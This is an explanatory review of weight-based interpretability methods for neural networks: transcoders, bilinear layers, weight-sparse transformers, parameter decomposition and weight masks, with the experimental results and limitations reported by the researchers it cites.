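Combining weights with joint activity picked out far more important features than either did alone, so the weights contain information that the activity statistics lack. The size of the effects is less certain, since freezing random features in CLIP raised its accuracy by six points. The test shows that the chosen features matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the connections drawn between them are correct. A feature could be important for a class and still affect it through a different route from the one in the circuit.

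### Same output by another route

All of these connections belong to the transcoder, which learns to match an MLP layer's output on the training text but may compute that output differently. Suppose a layer computes |x|, and x is positive throughout the training text. A transcoder with a single feature that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise would match the layer perfectly on that text and have simple, readable weights. But when x is −3, it would give 0 instead of 3.

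Dunefsky and colleagues found a milder version of this with a feature for the word "caught". In GPT-2 Small, the feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball", so it responded to the participle but barely to the past tense. When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost most of the distinction, so even a careful reading of their weights would not have revealed how the model makes it.

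Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap in several ways:

- The transcoder for the 18-layer model missed 11.5% of the MLP layers' output by their measure of reconstruction error, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed 21.7%.
- With every MLP layer of the 18-layer model replaced, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They had left out the easy cases, which the model gets right with at least 80% confidence.
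- When they removed features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the substitute predicted.
- Changes to the original model and to the substitute had similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two drifted apart over further layers.

For a single prompt, researchers can make the substitute's output match the model's exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder missed as an error term. But the error terms are unexplained, and matching outputs still don't guarantee the same mechanism. In one example, about countries and their capitals, the cross-layer transcoder replaces a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other with a single early step. If the model actually builds up the answer gradually, this simpler account is wrong.

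They reply that training on varied text and requiring a match at every layer, instead of only at the end, should help. Neither choice is a guarantee, so they test the mechanisms they propose by changing features in the original model. In their case studies, the effects usually went in the expected direction. The tests were coarse, because they typically changed several features at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. An explanation read from a transcoder therefore starts out as a hypothesis about the original network, even if every step follows from the transcoder's weights.

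### Layers that multiply

A bilinear layer avoids the on/off step altogether. Each of its units takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, which gives (w · x)(v · x). To read how the layer affects some output direction, let uₖ be the weight of unit k in that direction. The output is

Σₖ uₖ (wₖ · x)(vₖ · x) = xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σₖ uₖ (wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ)

The interaction matrix Q has one entry for every pair of inputs and is computed entirely from the weights. It describes the layer's effect on that output exactly, for every possible input.

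Take two inputs and two units, x₁(x₁ + 2x₂) and x₂(2x₁ + x₂), with an output that adds them. The total is x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂², so Q has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). This matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so these are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. We can now write the output as

(3/2)(x₁ + x₂)² − (1/2)(x₁ − x₂)²

The layer's output is high when the two inputs are large and have the same sign, and negative when they are equal and opposite. Other units, such as x₁(x₁ + 4x₂) and x₂², can produce the same matrix, so the eigenvectors describe what the layer computes regardless of which units it uses.

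A bilinear layer would make it easy to read the multiplication step in modular addition from the weights, which Nanda and colleagues did not do for their network. If the layer's symmetric matrix has ½ in the entries that pair cos wa with cos wb, and −½ in the entries that pair sin wa with sin wb, the layer outputs exactly cos(w(a+b)). Gromov's squaring neurons form a bilinear layer in which the two weighted sums that each neuron multiplies are the same.

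Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied the method to image classifiers and small language models in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They found that a few eigenvectors often captured much of a matrix and were interpretable. They used the weights alone to construct adversarial images, detect overfitting and identify small circuits in language models. They describe bilinear layers as competitive with ordinary ones in performance, so the loss of capability appears to be small.

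The method has other limitations. It only works on a network with bilinear layers, so it cannot explain an existing model that uses ReLUs. It also analyzes only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply inputs together in groups of four, and each further layer doubles the size of the group. With 128 inputs, a table of pairs has 16,384 entries, while a table of groups of four has 268 million. And in the middle of a language model, someone still has to find out what the inputs and the output direction stand for.

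### Networks with mostly zero weights

A network with very few connections is easier to interpret, whatever its nonlinearity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They reduced the share of nonzero weights during training, to about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

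They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (individual entries in the network's internal vectors) that still reached a loss of 0.15, roughly an 86% probability for the right answer, with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a normal, dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

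The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value selects the matching quote.

The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits. They also counted all the connections that touch each circuit's parts, because someone reading the weights without a task in mind would have to sort through them.

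| Task | Parts of the circuit | Connections that touch them | Readable without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quote | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts they left out | Likely to be difficult |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

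The researchers tested a prediction from their explanation of the list circuit. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far. A later head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. For example, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The full model did start making this mistake on long lists. The researchers could also make it mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted errors that nobody had seen and that there was no other reason to expect.

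Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger sparse models improve on both counts, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and hope at best to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

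### One description per weight

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, though the same weights may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* asks whether a single weight has one role across all text. The procedure is automatic:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model for up to 100 short rules, written as Python functions, that say where the weight matters. One example is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
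3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, then only where it does not, and measure how much of the lost performance returns each time.

A rule passes if restoring the weight on tokens where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it on all other tokens recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would recover all the lost performance without explaining anything.

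The study tested Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The strictest test uses ten more samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high.

| Model | Same text that produced the rule | New text | Strictest test |
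|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure, that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description, falls between the lenient and strict results for the sparse models. The strict figures of 10 to 15% are a safer guide. The gap between sparse and dense models is much clearer than any of the percentages. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the four networks ranked in the same order with every language model tried.

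A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what it does. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule. Some rules apply to single digits, others to numbers of two or three digits. They are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they do not explain how the network uses the result. The figures may also be too low, because a rule about nearby tokens cannot express conditions such as "inside an open string" or "refers to a person".

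### From readable networks back to ordinary ones

A sparse network may learn to do a task in a way that a dense one never would. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same small circuits appear in both. Their best evidence is that the long-list error also occurs in dense models of similar ability. That makes a shared mechanism more likely, but a dense model could lose track of brackets in a long list for other reasons. Even within a sparse model, a circuit that solves the task when everything else stays at its average value may differ somewhat from what the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect, and Drori's 2026 post about the story models is titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

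To link the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. "Bridges" translate activations between the models at every layer, and training also required text predictions to stay accurate when computation switched from one model to the other partway through. They then edited the sparse model's channel for quote type and translated the edit into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The sparse model can therefore help locate information in the dense one, but it is not independent evidence that the two work alike, because training pushed them to match.

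Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, is a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into units, but each of those connects to nearly every input and output. (Parameter decomposition, the subject of the next section, splits weights into parts by training a decomposition on text.)

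The method chooses A and B to keep the error small on a sample of the model's activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. A variant uses no data and makes AB as close to W as possible. In tests on GPT-2 Small and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, the researchers replaced one MLP matrix at a time. They matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the training data. At that accuracy, their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reproduce or disrupt a task. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. This required retraining the nonzero entries, because the small errors in each matrix add up.

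This substitute stays closer to the original than a transcoder does because it leaves the nonlinear steps unchanged. For an input h, the error is h(W − AB). Its length is at most the length of h times the largest factor by which W − AB stretches any vector, a factor computable from the weights. This bound may be loose, but it also holds for untested inputs.

However, fewer connections do not make the units meaningful, and a matrix can have several equally sparse factorizations. For example, suppose a matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), where each row lists the weights from one input to two outputs. One factorization has a unit that reads both inputs and sends 1 to both outputs, plus a unit that sends an extra 1 from the second input to the second output. Another gives each input its own unit, which sends (1, 1) for the first input and (1, 2) for the second. Both reproduce the matrix exactly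 with six nonzero entries, but only the first has a unit that the two inputs share.

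## Splitting the weights into parts

A weight matrix can be split exactly in many ways. Parameter decomposition tries to choose among them by testing the parts on the network itself. Researchers look for parts that add up to the original weights and that they can switch off on each input where the network does not need them. Like sparse factors but unlike transcoders, these parts leave the network's nonlinear steps unchanged.

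### Four requirements

All the weights of a network, written out in one list, form a single long vector. A decomposition is a set of vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Each one is a candidate for a separate mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues have four requirements:

1. The components sum to the network's weights.
2. The network needs only a few of them on any given input.
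3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is the easiest to underrate. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input. Someone could split this weight into parts of 2, 2 and −2, and claim that even inputs need only the first 2 and odd inputs only the second. The parts sum to 2, and using only the claimed part for each input always gives the right output. But on an even input, removing only the supposedly unneeded −2 leaves a weight of 4, so the output is twice what it should be. This split therefore fails the third requirement, while a single part of 2 meets it.

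The same trick works on a network of any size. Someone could create one component for every training text that reproduces the network's output on that text, then add a last component so that they all sum to the network's weights. The result meets the first two requirements, but it is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works.

Under the third requirement, components that cancel each other also count as needed. If one raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. The requirement lets researchers combine explanations as well. If the network needs components A and B on one text, and B and C on another, then A, B and C together should be enough for both.

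### From whole copies to small pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for a given input, then trained the k most important ones to reproduce the network's output by themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that three problems confined it to very small networks. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. The user had to choose k in advance, and only a narrow range of settings worked. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

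Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix W into pieces that each consist of two vectors:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an input x, a piece adds (v · x)u to the matrix's output, so it reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. A matrix from 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million weights, but u and v together have 3,840 numbers. Researchers can later group pieces into larger components if the network uses them together.

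A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which matters when features overlap. If a matrix places five features in a plane, singular value decomposition splits it into at most two parts, not one for each feature.

### One step of training

The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps these pieces and adds a harsher test. Each training step works like this:

1. The original network runs on a batch of text, and the software records its activations and output probabilities.
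2. A second network reads those activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. The software multiplies each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. A piece with an importance of 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its size, and a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink to nothing.
4. In one run, the values of r are random. In another, an optimizer called the adversary picks the values that change the output most.
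5. Training adjusts the pieces and the second network to reduce a total of five penalties.

| Penalty on | Requirement it serves | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the output under the adversary's removals | Any combination is removable | 0.5 |
| Changes in the output under random removals | Any combination is removable | 0.5 |
| Total importance of all pieces | Few pieces per input | 0.0002 |
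| Importance of frequently used pieces | Simple pieces | 0.0001 |
| Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the pieces | Sum to the weights | 10,000,000 |

The multipliers look unbalanced because the penalties are in different units. Whatever part of the weights the pieces miss becomes a leftover component, so the pieces and this component add up exactly to the weights. The leftover component's importance is always zero, so the network has to work without it.

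The penalty on frequent use discourages combining two unrelated mechanisms into one piece when they write in the same direction. The total-importance penalty doesn't, because it is the same for one piece that is necessary on 1,000 tokens as for two pieces that are each necessary on 500. The frequency penalty multiplies each piece's count by log₂(1 + count), which gives 1,000 × 9.97 = 9,970 for the combined piece and 2 × 500 × 8.97 = 8,970 for the two separate ones.

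The second network is a weakness if the aim is to read an explanation from the weights. In the 2026 experiment it is a transformer with about 540 million weights, by my count from its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also reads the text in both directions, so it can use later tokens, which the model cannot. The pieces are parts of the model's weights, but the explanation of when each piece matters comes from this larger network, which nobody has explained.

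### Toy networks with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the stochastic version on toy networks for which they could work out what the mechanisms should be.

| Toy network | Expected mechanisms | Pieces found |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 5 features in 2 dimensions | One direction per feature | 5, each matching one direction (cosine similarity 1.000) |
| The same, plus a middle matrix that copies its input | The same, plus a copying step that every input needs | 5, plus 2 for the copying step |
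| Computes 100 functions with 50 neurons | One input mechanism per function; uncertain for the output matrix | 100 in the input matrix; 50 in the output matrix, which the network uses together |
| Computes about 100 functions with neurons in two or three layers | Mechanisms that span the layers | Matching pieces in every layer |

The attribution-based method made the directions in the first network about 10% too short. It failed on the second network and worked poorly with more than two layers.

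The copying step is a good test for feature splitting, in which some methods produce narrower features as the user allows more of them. A transcoder could keep dividing the copying step into features for more specific inputs, since each input would then need fewer features. The pieces cannot be divided this way, because they must sum to the copying matrix and must not disrupt the output when the network does not need them.

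The results for the third network's output matrix are less reassuring. The attribution-based method had split the matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function, whereas the stochastic method produced 50 pieces that amount to a single part. The researchers had thought either answer possible. They now favour the single part because it matches the original neurons more closely, and they blame a badly chosen k for the earlier result. But the stochastic method also gave about one piece per function when they set the importance penalty too high. They could tell that this setting was wrong from the higher reconstruction error, which would be the main warning in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows.

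### Why random removal is not enough

Random removals worked on toy networks but missed serious failures in language models. Suppose the output breaks only when ten particular pieces all shrink by at least 90%. If all ten have an importance of 0, a random r shrinks them all that much once in 10 billion tries. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, the adversary could choose removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

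However, an adversary with complete freedom is too strict. Under superposition, mechanisms that an input does not use still add a little noise. If 100 of them each add 1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel. But an adversary that removes all the negative ones can push the total to about 50, even though no real mechanism is missing. To limit this, the researchers test the decomposition with one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so the adversary has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

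### A complete language model

They then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, covering the 28 million outside the embedding and unembedding matrices. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. The model needs an average of 205 pieces per token.

The model's loss on new text was 2.71. Using all the pieces without the leftover component gave 2.72. Randomly removing pieces raised the loss to 2.84, and keeping only those above an importance cutoff raised it to 2.94–3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that range after 8–12% of its training, so these pieces alone reproduce a noticeably weaker model.

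The adversary's removals changed the output more. After 20 optimization steps, they changed it by 0.83 nats on average (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move), and after 160 steps by 25 nats. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would change it by at most 10.8 nats. The third requirement therefore holds for random removals and a weak adversary but fails badly against a stronger one. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, for the reason above, but they think much more is achievable.

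#### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with only the pieces that each input needs. At the same sparsity, the pieces gave a lower loss under all three ways of counting sparsity. But the transcoders had learned to match each layer's output, while the pieces had learned to match the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the pieces' advantage was instead stability. The table gives the increase in loss.

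| Method | Each layer receives the original input | Each layer receives input with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Weight pieces | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders can perform better under the conditions they were trained in, but the table suggests that they partly learn to compensate for one another's errors. The pieces work under both conditions, probably because training exposes them to many kinds of partial removal.

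The pieces also showed little feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by the count used in this test. Larger transcoders used nearly all their extra features, and 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one counterpart in a large one, compared with 2.7% for the pieces. This is good evidence that the extra transcoder features were mostly finer divisions of the old ones.

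#### Attention across several heads

The query and key pieces, most of which span several heads, also split each attention score into a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece:

(what the query piece reads) × (fixed strength of the pair) × (what the key piece reads)

The strength in the middle depends only on the weights and the distance between the two tokens. To tell whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention, the researchers also needed the typical sign of each piece's activation on text. The weights alone do not determine this sign, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a piece unchanged.

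In the second layer, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is strongly active when the verb follows almost any subject, but it usually counts as needed only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". This is because the two key pieces with the largest fixed interaction strengths with it respond to "it" and to "there", so the query has no match after "he" or "they". The mechanism sits mainly in one head and partly in another. It is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

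Longer chains of pieces are much harder to follow. To explain why the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >", the researchers needed 158 pieces. Removing two of them from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely, so these two pieces matter for choosing the right kind of bracket. The arrows between pieces in such a circuit show only how strongly one piece affects another on that prompt. They do not specify the calculation, so nobody could compute the model's output from the diagram.

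#### Different runs, different pieces

If the method finds the network's real parts, two runs from different random starts should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues compared each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the pieces read, 0.48 for those they write, and 0.28 for whole pieces. Untrained pieces scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Transcoders that matched the model's final output scored 0.35–0.44, and ones that matched each layer's output scored 0.61–0.81.

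Some disagreement between runs is harmless. For example, a copying matrix in two dimensions splits into two pieces in infinitely many ways, and only their sum matters. Grouping pieces into larger components should remove that kind of disagreement, but it raised the similarity between runs only from 0.28 to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, just as many different weights can give the same function. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

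#### Editing a prediction by hand

A stronger test is to use the pieces to change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction that one of these pieces writes with the direction that raises the score of "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

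They compared the edit with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small change to its weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers picked emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them, which made this a favourable case. The edit is evidence that this piece's label is roughly right, but it is weak evidence about the other 10,000.

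### Decomposing one task at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation required by decomposing only what a network needs for chosen inputs. Training uses one stream of text containing those inputs and another of ordinary text. A catch-all component holds the rest of the weights. The adversary can remove this component on the chosen inputs, so the other pieces must handle them without it, but it stays in place on ordinary text.

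Without the second stream, the pieces would be right only for the chosen inputs. In a toy network that stores five features, training on one feature leaves the weights for the other four arbitrary, because those weights never receive an input. Removing such a piece from the real network would have unpredictable effects.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS (the code that sets the appearance of web pages). It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but lost most of its ability in other languages, and on English it mostly predicted "the".

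Their best evidence comes from a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embeddings. The model had memorized the endings of two common lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found pieces specific to each line and swapped the directions that two pairs of them write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They chose these two pairs in advance and tried no others, so they did not pick a success from many attempts. Swapping the pieces is a stricter test than removing them because training did not optimize them to be exchangeable, but short memorized phrases are an easy case.

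The same task shows how much the pieces depend on the data. In the four-layer model, the targeted method used 77 pieces for the two import lines, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same inputs. If two mechanisms are always active together on the chosen text, the method can merge them into one piece, and the merge can't be detected from that text. Two targeted runs from different random starts agreed well, so the pieces can be reproducible even though other training data would give a different set.

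A network may also have two mechanisms that do the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number with either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces because one layer was enough to reproduce the output. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Deleting a fact from a model would require finding every copy of it.

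### The weights do not show which parts are in use

The September 2026 paper *Weights Read and Write Features* argues that a matrix's weights alone do not determine which decomposition the network uses. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix that copies its input can be split into pieces that copy the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or into pieces that copy (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the network's activations always lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs only one piece of the first pair but both pieces of the second. If they lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true. The matrix is the same in both cases, so choosing between the two pairs requires information about the activations.

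Earlier methods also use activations, to determine how important each piece is. The new method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, links activations and weights more closely. It learns a set of activation features and gives each feature one piece of the weight matrix, which is on only when the feature is active. The active pieces together must reproduce the matrix's output directly, so the training signal does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

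The researchers tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
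| Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Poor tuning may explain part of the adversarial method's low scores, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that several of its settings need extensive adjustment for each new model. Giving the adversarial method the same direct training signal raised its scores only to 0.25 and 0.24 on the larger models.

To get this improvement, the new method drops two of the four requirements. Its pieces do not have to sum to the weights, and the inactive ones do not have to be removable in every combination. A lookup table with one part per topic could also score well on the odd-one-out test, so removing pieces from the real matrix is a better check. In Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces that the method linked to one feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. This shows that the pieces correspond to something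 in the weights, but not that they fully account for the weights.

The researchers also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the result with a circuit that earlier work had found. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They found pieces that correspond to its known steps, including one that detects the repeated name. When they removed a pair of pieces from the head that steers the model away from "John", most of the attention to that name disappeared. Some pieces were too broad. For example, one represented "token after a name", while the known mechanism distinguishes between names.

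### What researchers still have to choose

Simplicity has no agreed definition. The adversarial method limits each piece to one reading direction and one writing direction, and penalizes frequent use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to believe these are the best measures. Even a few pieces can produce a complicated calculation, because they can interact through the neurons' nonlinear step. Grouping pieces into larger components depends on another setting, which the researchers did not tune carefully.

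Researchers must also choose how strong to make the adversary. If it is too weak, components that merely imitate the output can pass, and if it is too strong, it exploits noise and rejects good components. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model. This standard is sensible for practical work, but it makes the right decomposition depend partly on what people plan to do with it.

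All these methods also assume that a network has separable parts and does not use all of them on every input. If a network used every part on every input, the only valid component would be the whole set of weights. Bushnaq and colleagues note in a footnote that their components can be candidates for a network's true mechanisms only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

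## Weight masks

Unlike parameter decomposition, which divides weights into new pieces, a weight mask either keeps each weight unchanged or sets it to zero. Researchers freeze a trained network and search for a mask that leaves a small subnetwork able to do one task, such as adding two numbers. They then propose that subnetwork as the circuit for the task. But choosing which weights to delete is a form of training, so a mask can produce an ability that the original network didn't have.

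### Learning a mask

Even 1,000 weights allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different masks, so researchers search with gradient descent, the method that trains ordinary networks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, do it like this:

1. Every weight gets a score l, which sets the probability of keeping it to σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). A score of 2.2 means 90%, which is where all weights start, and a score of −2.2 means 10%.
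2. At each training step, the software draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 for every weight and computes s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)). If s is above 0.5, the weight's gate is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The gate turns out to be 1 with probability exactly σ(l).
3. The network runs on examples of the task with every weight multiplied by its gate. The loss is the error on the task plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores.
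4. Gradient descent adjusts the scores and never the weights. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the software uses the slope of s instead.
5. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 50%.

The gates have to be 0 or 1 because a gate that could take any value would rescale the weights, which might change what the network computes. If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks seem to share more weights than they do, while too strong a penalty removes weights that the task needs. To set the penalty, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on everything the network can do, raise the penalty until accuracy starts to drop, and then lower it slightly.

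### Accuracy from random weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to untrained networks with random weights. Without a mask, these networks were about 10% accurate, which is chance for ten classes. The table shows accuracy with masks and with ordinary training.

| Task | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask with two adjustments | Ordinary training |
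|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The simple rule keeps weights that would have grown large and kept their sign under ordinary training. One adjustment gives all the weights in a layer the same size, with random signs. The other scales up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. Zhou and colleagues call these masks supermasks and conclude that masking is a kind of training.

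The effect also holds for much larger networks. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer of a random network with 69 million weights (*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, 2019). With only those 20.6 million weights, the network correctly classified 73.3% of photographs on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights also got 73.3%, and the large network got 78.1% after ordinary training.

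Masking a random network can approximate a trained one because there are so many subsets of random weights to choose from. Suppose a trained network has a weight of 0.7, and a random network has five routes from the same input to the same output, with strengths 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.52. Keeping the first three gives 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.27 = 0.69, which is close to 0.7. Five routes have 32 subsets, and each extra route doubles that number, so the typical error roughly halves each time.

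This is the idea behind *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020), which proves that a random network only needs to be wider than a target network by a logarithmic factor to contain a subnetwork that comes close to the target's accuracy. The proof builds on the fact that a mask can approximate a weighted sum of d inputs to within ε by choosing from about d log(dℓ/ε) random coefficients, where ℓ is the number of layers. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) had already established that a large enough random network contains good approximations of smaller ones. It also proves that deleting whole neurons from a large enough two-layer network can produce an approximation of any other two-layer network with the same first-layer weights and bounded second-layer weights.

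These theorems prove that good subnetworks exist, but not that a search will find them. Finding one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known fast method is guaranteed to succeed. The supermask experiments show that gradient descent often works well enough anyway.

A mask may not be unique. Keeping a different three of the five routes also gives 0.69 (0.83 − 0.66 + 0.52).

### Two additions in one network

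Masks can help show whether a trained network reuses the same weights for the same operation. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums modulo 100, a+b and c+d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A programmer would write one adder and use it twice. To test whether the networks did the same, the researchers trained one mask on each sum and compared the weights that the masks kept.

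The masks for a+b and c+d had little in common, so the networks had apparently learned addition twice. With the mask for a+b, an ordinary feedforward network got 100% on a+b and 1% on c+d, which is chance. With that mask inverted, so that only the weights it had deleted remained, the network got 94% on c+d and 20% on a+b. In the same test, an LSTM got 100% on c+d and 2% on a+b.

This conclusion assumes that the method can detect shared weights when they exist. To test that, the researchers copied the first- and last-layer weights for one sum over those for the other, so the hidden layers processed both sums in the same way. The masks then agreed almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

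They also checked whether masking had changed the computation by masking only about half of a network's layers. Accuracy fell little in almost every case, so the masked layers still produced signals that the unmasked ones could use. It fell more for a very large feedforward network on the two sums when they masked the layers near the input. They suspect that this network adds up several alternative routes and that the mask had cut some of them halfway.

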